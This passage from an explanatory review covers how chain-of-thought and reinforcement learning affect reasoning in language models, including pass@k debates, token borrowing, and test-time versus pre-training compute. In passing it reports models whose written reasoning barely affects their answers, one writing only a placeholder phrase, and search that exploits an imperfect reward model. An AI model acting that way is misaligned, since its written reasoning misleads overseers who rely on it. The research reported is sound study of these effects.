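Li and colleagues trained small transformers on rearrangements of five objects. Those that answered immediately mostly got about 20% right, the same as guessing one of five positions. Those that wrote out the intermediate orders solved the task. The written steps also gave them more labels to learn from, so the researchers trained other networks to predict the intermediate orders without reading them back. These networks didn't solve the task, so the extra labels alone can't explain the benefit.

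In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many successive rearrangements of five objects a network can track in a single pass. They used the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce, and trained networks on the correct running result at every position. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers tracked about 8, 30 and 110 rearrangements respectively. The count grew faster than the number of layers, as one would expect if the networks combined some of the rearrangements in parallel. Four-layer networks that wrote out every running result were right every time at all lengths tested, up to 128. Replacing the written steps with filler reduced accuracy to about 1 in 60, which is chance.

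Filler text gives a network more positions to compute on in parallel, but no extra sequential steps. This is compatible with Greenblatt's finding that filler helped recent models answer mathematics questions and questions that require several facts, since those questions may need parallel computation more than sequential steps.

The theorems are less informative about large models than these experiments might suggest. If one round of pairwise merging takes two layers, a 40-layer network could handle a million swaps in a single pass. But when He and colleagues described the task to Alibaba's Qwen3 models as a series of rotations of an object, no model got more than 3% right without a chain of thought, even with only four rotations. The models did just as badly on two other versions of the task that fixed-depth circuits can solve. The theorems can't explain these failures. The models had probably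 never learned to do such a task in one pass.

### Facts that never appear together

Written steps can help even when a question needs very few of them. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of asking about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia page about France names Paris but typically doesn't describe its climate, which the page about Paris does. A network trained on both pages has seen each fact but may never have seen France and the Parisian climate mentioned together. Prystawski and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning works because most text is local in this way, with closely related things described together.

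Suppose that $A$ affects $C$ only through $B$. Then

$$P(C\mid A)=\sum_B P(C\mid B)\,P(B\mid A).$$

Suppose $B$ is true 90% of the time when $A$ is true, and $C$ is true 80% of the time when $B$ is true and 10% of the time when $B$ is false. When $A$ is true, the probability of $C$ is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$. A network whose training data never included $A$ and $C$ together tends to give the overall rate of $C$ regardless of $A$, which is 0.45 if $B$ is true half of the time. If the network first writes down a value for $B$, it can use the links it has learned from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, and averaging its estimates over several attempts gives a result close to 0.73.

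Prystawski and colleagues proved that this advantage exists for variables arranged in a line when training shows only neighbouring pairs. They then tested it on random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables, training a small transformer on samples that each contained only a cluster of closely linked variables. They held out 25 strongly related pairs, so the two variables in each pair never appeared in the same sample. On these pairs, the transformer's estimates were much better when it first wrote out values for other variables that it chose itself. It did almost as well this way as when the researchers picked the ideal variables, whereas writing out irrelevant ones didn't help.

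The benefit of writing intermediate steps depended on the training data. Steps were unnecessary for pairs of variables that had appeared together in training, because the transformer's immediate estimates were already almost perfect. Steps also didn't help much when the variables in each training sample were mostly unrelated, because the transformer had learned no reliable links between them.

In this experiment, written reasoning let a pre-trained network estimate pairs of variables that its training data had left out, without any reinforcement learning. A line of 100 variables has 4,950 pairs, of which only 99 are neighbours, so a network that learns those 99 links could estimate the other pairs by chaining them. Chaining also needs less data. A transformer trained on nearly complete samples, including the 25 pairs, needed over three times as much training to estimate those pairs as well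 in one step. This is a simple case of the recombination that Chollet describes, and it depends on training coverage, as he and his colleagues say reasoning models do, because the network can't use a link that was missing from its training data. But the result also supports the view that pre-training and test-time reasoning are one process, since ordinary next-token prediction taught the transformer both the links and how to write useful steps between them.

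### What the theorems leave to training

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that weights with certain abilities exist. They point out that training may not find these weights, whereas the upper limits apply however a network learns. The constructions also carry out every step perfectly. A trained network that makes independent errors on the cups would need to get 99.99% of its steps right to have a 90% chance of finishing a thousand swaps without a mistake. Qwen3-32B is far less accurate than this on the rotation task. With its full chain of thought, it solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight.

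He and colleagues trained networks to write only some of the running results, such as every second one, so that each written step had to combine several rearrangements. None of these networks did better than chance. Yet a four-layer network can combine about 30 rearrangements in one pass if its training includes every running result, so combining several at once was probably too hard to learn from partial results rather than impossible to compute.

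*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a very simple transformer, with one layer and linear attention, trained by reinforcement learning to follow a path through a graph. It proves that rewarding only correct final answers leads the transformer to write out the path one point at a time. The method carries over to longer paths than those in training. Both results require enough short paths in training. Without them, learning becomes infeasible, much as R1-Zero could learn nothing from a question on which all its attempts failed.

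The theorems also don't show that a network will write useful steps when it is given a new task. Weights that track cups perfectly may be useless for a game with different rules. On an ARC puzzle, applying the rule usually takes few steps, and the hard part is finding it. A chain of thought gives a network room to propose and check candidate rules, but the theorems don't show whether training will produce a network that proposes good ones.

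### Whether the written steps affect the answer

A model could write out steps and still get its answer some other way. He et al. tested this by editing the chains of thought of four open reasoning models before making them answer. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points.

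The order of the reasoning may still have mattered, despite that last result. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain mostly follows the answer stated in it, even if the model needed the earlier steps to produce that answer. Shuffling whole sentences leaves the stated answer readable. Filler removes both the answer and the steps, so the large drops show that the models couldn't solve most of these problems in one pass, but not which steps they needed.

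Some reasoning steps seem to be unnecessary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated how probable the final answer already was after each step. Several families of reasoning models typically settled on an answer quite suddenly, often in a single step and well before they stopped writing. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% with a negligible loss of accuracy. The length of a chain can therefore greatly overstate how much useful computation it contains.

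Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with RLVR on each of 40 tasks. To measure this dependence, they cut the reasoning off at successive points and checked how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. The dependence fell during training on 19 of the tasks. On 18, it was close to zero at the end of training, so the model had in effect chosen its answer before writing anything. A Llama model trained on one number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a phrase from its instructions.

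Yu and colleagues also trained the Qwen model to answer the same tasks directly. On tasks where the reasoning version's answer barely depended on its reasoning and a second model could not follow that reasoning, the direct-answer version did about as well, scoring 5 points higher on average. On the remaining tasks, the reasoning version scored 18 points higher. Reasoning training can therefore improve a model by changing what it does in a single pass, so a higher score after training doesn't show that the model is using its chain of thought to adapt to each problem.

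The effect depends on the task. On the hardest problems in MATH, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, and the answers came to depend much more on the reasoning. He et al. found a similar result in small networks that could already write out rearrangements of five objects. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer, the networks were 71 to 80% accurate with their written steps and at chance without them. A model has to use its written steps to earn the reward when it can't do the task in a single pass.

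When a model can do part of a task in a single pass, reinforcement learning may leave it relying on that pass even though written steps would work better. Yu and colleagues studied eight tasks on which the reasoning had become almost irrelevant to the answers. Before reinforcement learning, they trained a model on examples of worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, with the final answers left out. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 50 to 63% with the larger sets of examples, compared with about 30% without any, and the answers depended much more on the reasoning. The examples may also have taught the model something about the tasks themselves. All the models in the study had 7 billion parameters or fewer and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so larger models with longer chains may behave differently.

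## Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out existing ones?

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, and that majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The survey of replications quoted earlier gives 71.0% instead of 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI interprets the improvement as the model developing its own reasoning strategies. On the elicitation view, the base model could already produce these solutions, and training only made them more frequent.

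R1-Zero's training loop is compatible with both readings. It strengthened the better of the model's 16 attempts at each question, so training had to start from what the base model wrote. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting away from a reference copy of itself, but DeepSeek-AI replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, about 25 times over the whole run. Small changes could therefore add up, and nothing in the loop kept R1-Zero permanently close to its base model.

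### What pass@k measures

An average accuracy of 15.6% could mean that the base model solves about a sixth of the problems every time, or that it solves every problem about a sixth of the time. Pass@k distinguishes the two. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has a probability of $1-0.98^{256}$, or about 99%, of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

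Suppose a base model has this 2% chance on each of ten problems, and that after reinforcement learning it always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. Its pass@1 rises from 2% to 70%, but its pass@256 falls from 99% to 70%. The two models have the same pass rate at about 60 attempts.

Making $k$ attempts once gives only a yes or a no for each problem, which is a noisy estimate. Researchers therefore draw a larger number of attempts, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and average this quantity over the problems:

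$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The ratio is the share of possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt is wrong. If one of four attempts is correct and $k$ is 2, three of the six possible pairs contain only wrong attempts, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed 25% into the earlier formula would give 44%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

### Base models that catch up

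*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and generally overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

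They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
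| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

In the first 150 steps, accuracy more than doubled while pass@256 barely changed. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms, and one finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 attempts. The clear loss on Omni-MATH came later, when the model improved much more on its training problems (from 26.1% to 42.5%) than on the test problems. At 128 questions per step, 450 steps cover the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, whereas R1-Zero covered its questions 1.6 times. Some of the loss may therefore come from overfitting to a small set of problems.

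The trained models also solved few problems that their base models could not. Given many attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23. A version trained by another group solved 19, all among those 23. Training had made the model's answers less varied, but this explains only part of the drop. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model sample more randomly, until its output was about as varied as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large $k$.

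The researchers checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. It was low, similar to that of the base model's own more typical solutions. This is weak evidence that the base model could already produce these solutions easily, because the test covered only two problems and an average over tokens can hide a few very unlikely ones. If the base model gives one crucial token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.1%, that token raises the perplexity by less than 1% but makes the solution about a thousand times less likely.

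### Lucky answers, short training and rare successes

With many attempts, a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even blind guessing would solve 64% of the problems in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the 12 AIME problems that their base model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and found a similar pattern on the other 18. They also read the solutions that reached the right answer on problems the models rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems in GSM8K, and for 5 of 6 problems in AIME. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

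*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes the metric to count an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. Wen and colleagues used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with the DAPO-trained version. On this metric, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024, which contradicts the claim that base models always catch up. But an 8-billion-parameter model derived from R1 judged the reasoning, and it may have preferred reasoning that looks like R1's. Wen and colleagues say that manual checks confirmed the judge was reliable.

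They also give a theorem for why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Suppose that correct reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and that a fifth of the attempts use correct reasoning. The mean reward is then 0.26 and its standard deviation 0.44. On average, correct reasoning has an advantage of +1.5 and faulty reasoning −0.4, so training favours correct reasoning even though nothing checks the reasoning itself. The result depends on correct reasoning succeeding more often. It also fails if the model can earn the reward without using its reasoning, as Yu and colleagues found on many tasks. The theorem is compatible with the elicitation view, because correct reasoning has to appear among the model's attempts before training can favour it.

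Another objection, made in the 2025 paper *ProRL*, is that the training was too short and too narrow. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also some loss in pass@k. They cite another group that found significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, most clearly on recent programming problems. The decline between 150 and 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' own run is evidence against this objection, but they leave open whether much larger runs would eventually surpass the base model.

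It is also debatable whether a model that succeeds once in several hundred attempts has the ability. Yue and colleagues concede that, with unlimited attempts, any model would eventually solve every problem by producing random tokens, but they argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. Counting a success within that many attempts is fair when a program can check the answers, but a 0.2% chance of being right is of little use to someone who has to submit a single answer.

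*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing steps more reliable can create new abilities. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If reinforcement learning on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model completes all ten 35% of the time. None of the steps was new, but the base model would almost never have solved the problem in 1,024 attempts. The solvable problems in Yue and colleagues' tests show little sign of this effect, so whether it occurs must depend on the problems and the training.

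### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which of the trained model's choices produce the improvement. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on mathematics and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts per problem and at most 8,192 tokens per attempt. Average accuracy rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then changed how the base model generated text, without changing its weights, to see how much of the gain each change recovered.

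In the simplest version of the elicitation view, training sharpens the base model's distribution, making likely solutions even more likely. Power sampling does this directly by drawing whole responses with probability proportional to $p^\alpha$, where $p$ is the base model's probability for the response and $\alpha$ was 4 in this experiment. A response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. There are too many possible responses to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and accepts or rejects each change with a probability chosen so that the results approximate the sharpened distribution.

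The inventors of power sampling had reported results close to reinforcement learning on MATH-500. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found a smaller gain there, from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. Across three pairs of models, power sampling recovered 18 to 27% of reinforcement learning's gain on MATH-500. It did not consistently recover any of the gain on AIME, where it scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 problems, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for always choosing the most probable token. Power sampling also produced more responses that ended in repetition or never reached an answer, so a longer token limit or different settings might help.

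The most successful change was to take some tokens from the trained model. At each position, the method compares the two models' most probable next tokens. If they differ, it uses the trained model's token. Otherwise, the base model samples a token as usual. The tokens differed at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's token there raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for the three pairs, one of which was a Llama pair.

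Every response produced by borrowing began with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, so Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested that word's effect separately.

| What writes the response | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
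| Base model, borrowing the trained model's token wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

A single word with no mathematical content recovered about a third of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright, I" instead was no better. After the same opening, using the trained model's later tokens added 5.2 points. Always using the base model's own top token where the two models disagreed accounted for less than a third of those points, so most of them came from the trained model's specific tokens.

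Zhang, Lu and colleagues could not replace those choices with simple rules. The trained model wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. Yet forcing the base model to write "Wait" between a formula and a new heading, where the trained model often writes it, lowered accuracy to 4.5%. When the rule forced "Wait" wherever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. DeepSeek-AI had described a sudden increase in R1-Zero's use of "wait" as an "aha moment", but the word evidently helps little unless it comes where something needs checking.

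### Whether these are only "a few decisions"

The borrowed tokens made up 4% of responses that averaged 6,217 tokens, or about 250 tokens per response, though the subtitle of *What RL Brings to Reasoning* describes them as "A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make". In a sample of successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three quarters of the changes replaced one ordinary word or phrase with another, and many probably had no effect on the answer.

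A high recovery rate is also partly built into the method. If both models always wrote their most probable token, borrowing the trained model's token wherever they disagreed would reproduce its response exactly, whatever it had learned. The rarity of disagreement is more informative, but it is still limited evidence that training added little, because most words in a solution follow from grammar and the line before. A good mathematician and a weak one continuing the same text would also agree on most words.

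The best evidence for the elicitation view is the effect of adding "Alright". That word taught the base model no mathematics, so the model must already have been able to solve some problems that it usually failed. In the borrowing experiment, the base model also generated the other 96% of the text, so it could evidently continue from a better choice.

But the failure of power sampling counts against the idea that training only makes the base model's most likely solutions more frequent. The trained model seems to have learned which step to take at a particular point, which neither the base model's top choices nor a fixed rule supplied. Zhang, Lu and colleagues suggest that training may improve a model's ability to recognise when its reasoning has gone wrong. This would fit Chollet's account fairly well, with pre-training supplying the operations and reinforcement learning improving the choice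 of which to use next. However, AIME problems resemble much published mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could make such choices on an unfamiliar kind of task.

The pass@256 results also weaken the case for using pass@k curves to judge what training has taught. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of problems and the trained model 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The borrowing method solved 67.5%. This was significantly more than the trained model and possibly more than the base model, though the confidence interval for the latter difference runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, in proportions that gave the same pass@1, solved only 61.5%. The trained model had therefore learned choices that were useful for more problems than it could solve by itself. A trained model's pass@k reflects both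 what it has learned and the variety it has lost. Zhang, Lu and colleagues caution that their method runs two models at every token, and that no finite number of attempts can prove a solution was unavailable to the base model.

### Random rewards and the trouble with Qwen

Most of these experiments rely on Alibaba's Qwen models, which respond unusually well to reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards can improve some Qwen models. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so it is hard to see how the models could have learned new mathematics from it.

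One suspected cause is contamination. If Qwen's training text included benchmark problems and their answers, further training might make the model recall them more often. Researchers who use only Qwen models could then mistake better recall for better reasoning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed problems from the 2022 and 2023 AIME from their reinforcement learning data, but they couldn't remove anything from Alibaba's pre-training data.

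Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, favour another explanation, that Qwen models respond so well because they were mid-trained on text that resembles the later tasks. They cite work in which Llama models that had been mid-trained on structured reasoning gained about as much from reinforcement learning as Qwen models did. The two explanations are compatible, and both mean that an apparent effect of reinforcement learning may depend on training data that nobody outside the company has seen.

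### Training from scratch on known data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem by training models of 100 million parameters entirely on artificial word problems. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, and takes a known number of arithmetic operations to solve. Pre-training used 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. An attempt counted as correct only if the answer and every intermediate step were right, so lucky guesses could not raise pass@k.

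On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems it used for training. The base model already solved nearly all of these in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems longer than those in pre-training. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which this training did not include and which the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts. Training on problems that were far too hard did not bring such gains.

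This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, at least longer problems of a familiar kind. It also suggests why other studies disagree. Zhang, Neubig and Yue think earlier researchers found no new abilities because they tested areas of mathematics and programming that pre-training had covered well, whereas positive results came from artificial tasks it had covered little. This can't be the whole explanation, since Yue and colleagues' base model still failed about 31% of the Omni-MATH test problems after 256 attempts, which left room for improvement. But training used only eight attempts per question, so the model rarely had a success to learn from on the hardest problems.

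*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same diagnosis and concludes that the developer has to provide extra structure. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend choosing problems that the model fails when given one attempt but solves when given many, and updating the selection as the model improves. Problems that were once out of reach become usable for training.

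The base model also needed some familiarity with a subject before reinforcement learning could teach it to solve longer problems about that subject. In another experiment, pre-training included problems of every length about one setting but only two-operation problems about a second. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0.1% of pre-training or less, the models did not learn to solve its problems. At 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations. Many of their correct solutions to the longer problems had structures unlike those in the first setting, so the models were not just copying familiar solutions with new nouns.

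### Skills in new combinations

Longer chains of familiar operations are one kind of new combination. In 2025, Lifan Yuan and colleagues studied another kind. They taught a model individual functions, then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply one function to the result of another. Zhang, Neubig and Yue report that the trained models could handle combinations that were absent from training and that the base model could not handle.

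*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter requirement. Its problems were chains of calculations in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round, with each calculation using the previous result. Reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five calculations in a model that had first learned from worked examples of two-calculation chains. It brought no improvement in a model that had learned only the individual calculations. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible reason is that a model that never chains two calculations correctly never earns a reward for doing so, while Yuan and colleagues' model may have occasionally succeeded from the start.

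Training a model on each skill separately is usually not enough to teach it to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, models often scored over 69% on individual skills after reinforcement learning but mostly failed when a problem required two of them together. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on individual skills did not reliably carry over to combinations, although training on combined tasks did improve the individual skills.

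How well a model combines skills depends on the form of the combination as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. From 3, 5, 7 and 2, one can make 40 as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2), which splits the work into two equal parts, or 28 as 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)), which nests one part inside another on the right. After reinforcement learning, models could use more numbers than in training and build expressions of unseen shapes. They learned the balanced shapes first and remained unreliable on those nested to the right, perhaps because a model writing from left to right has to commit to "3 +" before it has worked out the rest. A general ability to combine skills should depend less on the shape of the expression.

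The effect also appears in larger models. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. It then tested models on chains of three problems, longer than any in training.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
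| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

These are averages over eight attempts, so they show that the models became more reliable on longer chains but not that the base models could never have solved them. A model that solves each part of a three-part chain 75% of the time completes 42% of the chains, and one that solves each part 90% of the time completes 73%. The gains therefore don't require a separate skill of combining problems. They also show that practice on pairs can be more useful than practice on single problems, even for models with 30 billion parameters.

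### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Training a model to imitate a stronger one can extend the range of problems it solves, even where reinforcement learning does not. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with one version trained by reinforcement learning and another trained to imitate R1's written reasoning. The imitating model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts, while the model trained by reinforcement learning lost its lead over the base model as attempts increased. They conclude that this kind of imitation, called distillation, can teach new reasoning patterns. But R1 is nearly a hundred times larger than the model imitating it, so the comparison is better evidence that a strong teacher helps than that imitation is generally superior to reinforcement learning.

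Zhang, Neubig and Yue made a more even comparison with their small models, dividing a fixed amount of compute between imitation and reinforcement learning. The imitation stage was a form of mid-training in which the model learned to predict worked solutions. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. On new problems of the same length, pass@1 was highest when 80% of the compute went to imitation. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, the models did better when most of the compute went to reinforcement learning. Even then, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points.

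## Can one kind of scaling replace the other?

If pre-training and test-time reasoning were the same process, a given amount of compute should produce the same improvement whichever one a developer used it for. If reasoning only drew on what pre-training had stored, a system without pre-training should be unable to adapt to a new task. Researchers have tested the first prediction directly on language models. The evidence on the second comes from small networks that solve puzzles without any training on human text.

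### Two ways to spend compute on an answer

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of scaling on 500 competition problems from MATH, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the smaller model. They chose mathematics because they expected extra test-time computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it.

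One of their methods was search guided by a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution. To train it without human labels, they had PaLM finish solutions from intermediate steps and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N complete solutions and a program adds up the scores of those that reach the same answer, then picks the answer with the highest total. Three solutions that share an answer and score 0.4 each would beat a single one scoring 0.9. Beam search uses the scores while the model is still writing solutions. With a budget of 16, the model might write 16 first steps, keep the four with the highest scores, write four continuations of each, and repeat until it has complete solutions.

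Beam search was much better than best-of-N with small budgets but often worse with large ones. On easy problems, its accuracy fell as the budget grew, apparently because the search found solutions that the reward model scored too highly. Some of these ended in repetitive steps, and others were only one or two steps long. More test-time compute can therefore lower a model's accuracy when the reward model is imperfect.

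The other method was revision, in which the model learns to correct its earlier attempts. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM on sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. Accuracy rose gradually as the model wrote more revisions, even beyond the four in its training sequences. But the model also changed about 38% of its correct answers to wrong ones, so the researchers used a verifier or a majority vote to choose among all the attempts.

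The best way to use the compute budget depended on a problem's difficulty, which the researchers measured by PaLM's success rate over 2,048 attempts. On easy problems, revising one answer repeatedly worked best. Harder problems needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts, since the first attempt might have taken the wrong approach. Choosing the mixture by difficulty let the researchers beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute (for example, 64 attempts instead of 256). On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method made much progress.

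### What the exchange rate depends on

For the comparison with pre-training, Snell and colleagues used a model with about 14 times as many parameters, which answered each problem once. At roughly $6N$ operations per token for training and $2N$ for answering, a model $M$ times larger costs $M$ times as much both to train and to run. A developer who keeps the smaller model can spend the difference on answers. This multiplies its inference compute by

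$$M + 3(M-1)\,\frac{D_{\text{pre-training}}}{D_{\text{answers}}},$$

where the two $D$s are the numbers of tokens used in pre-training and in answering. The first term is there because each token from the larger model costs $M$ times as much. The second is the saving on training, and it is large when the model will answer few questions.

The researchers tried ratios of 0.16, 0.79 and 22 answering tokens per pre-training token. For a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, that would be about 0.22, 1.1 and 31 trillion answering tokens. The table shows how much inference compute the smaller model gets when $M$ is 14. The last two columns illustrate what it could do with that compute if it made independent attempts and a perfect checker chose among them.

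| Answering tokens per pre-training token | Inference compute for the smaller model | Chance of solving a problem it gets right 5% of the time | Chance of solving a problem it gets right 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | over 99.9% | 23% |
| 0.79 | 63 times | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 16 times | 56% | 2% |

If the larger model solves each of these problems half of the time, then in every row extra attempts are the better use of compute for the first problem, and the larger model is the better use for the second.

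In experiments by Snell and colleagues, test-time compute beat a larger model on easy and medium problems, and sometimes on hard ones, when there were few answers to produce. The larger model was usually better when there were many answers to produce or the problems were the hardest. They conclude that pre-training and test-time compute are not exchangeable one for one.

Part of this result follows from how difficulty was defined. If the smaller model almost never solves a problem, a few hundred more attempts can't help much. When each attempt has a small chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is close to $kp$, so doubling $p$ helps about as much as doubling $k$. Pre-training and sampling would be interchangeable at a fixed rate if a given amount of pre-training always multiplied $p$ by the same factor. But pre-training might raise $p$ tenfold on one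 problem and a thousandfold on another that depends on a theorem the smaller model never learned.

The comparison was uneven. The compute budget left out the 2,048 attempts used to measure each problem's difficulty, which is eight times the largest search budget. The larger model had no extra test-time compute, and it had more parameters but no more training data. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 14-fold increase in compute would reduce the loss of a Chinchilla-sized model about 20% more if parameters and data grew in equal proportion than if only parameters grew. The experiment also predates o1, and reinforcement learning has since made long chains of thought much more effective than the methods it tested. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact point where one kind of compute overtakes the other.

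### Later measurements

Test-time compute can make up for a very large difference in model size on some benchmarks. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, and that a 3-billion-parameter model beat it on both MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. Compute per token is proportional to model size, so a 1-billion-parameter model can write about 400 solutions with the compute the larger model uses for one, not counting the reward model that scores them. The best strategy again depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem. Both tests have answers that are easy to compare, and neither measures knowledge of other subjects.

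Comparing scores with dollar costs gives a rougher measure of how much test-time compute helps on puzzles. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to ARC-AGI-1, uses the same format with more complex tasks. Chollet and colleagues report that a program from the company Poetiq, which has a model refine its answers using feedback, raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on these tasks from 31% to 54%. The cost per task rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31. Nobody retrained the model, so the 23-point gain came from test-time compute alone, but we don't know how much pre-training would have produced the same gain.

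Developers also have to choose how to combine pre-training and test-time reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits a scaling law that treats model size, training tokens and the number of attempts per question as parts of one compute budget. Under this law, the best model is much smaller than Chinchilla's rule recommends and is trained on more data per parameter. A larger model uses more compute on every attempt, whereas more training data improves each attempt without increasing the compute it uses. A developer who plans to use more test-time compute should therefore pre-train differently, but still needs to pre-train.

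### Turning reasoning into weights

In his Berkeley doctoral thesis, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, Snell (2026) calls pre-training and test-time reasoning "fundamentally very different processes". Pre-training compresses a lot of data into a network that responds quickly, while test-time reasoning works through each question separately and keeps nothing afterwards. The user has to wait for the reasoning, and the model may repeat the same work for each of several related questions.

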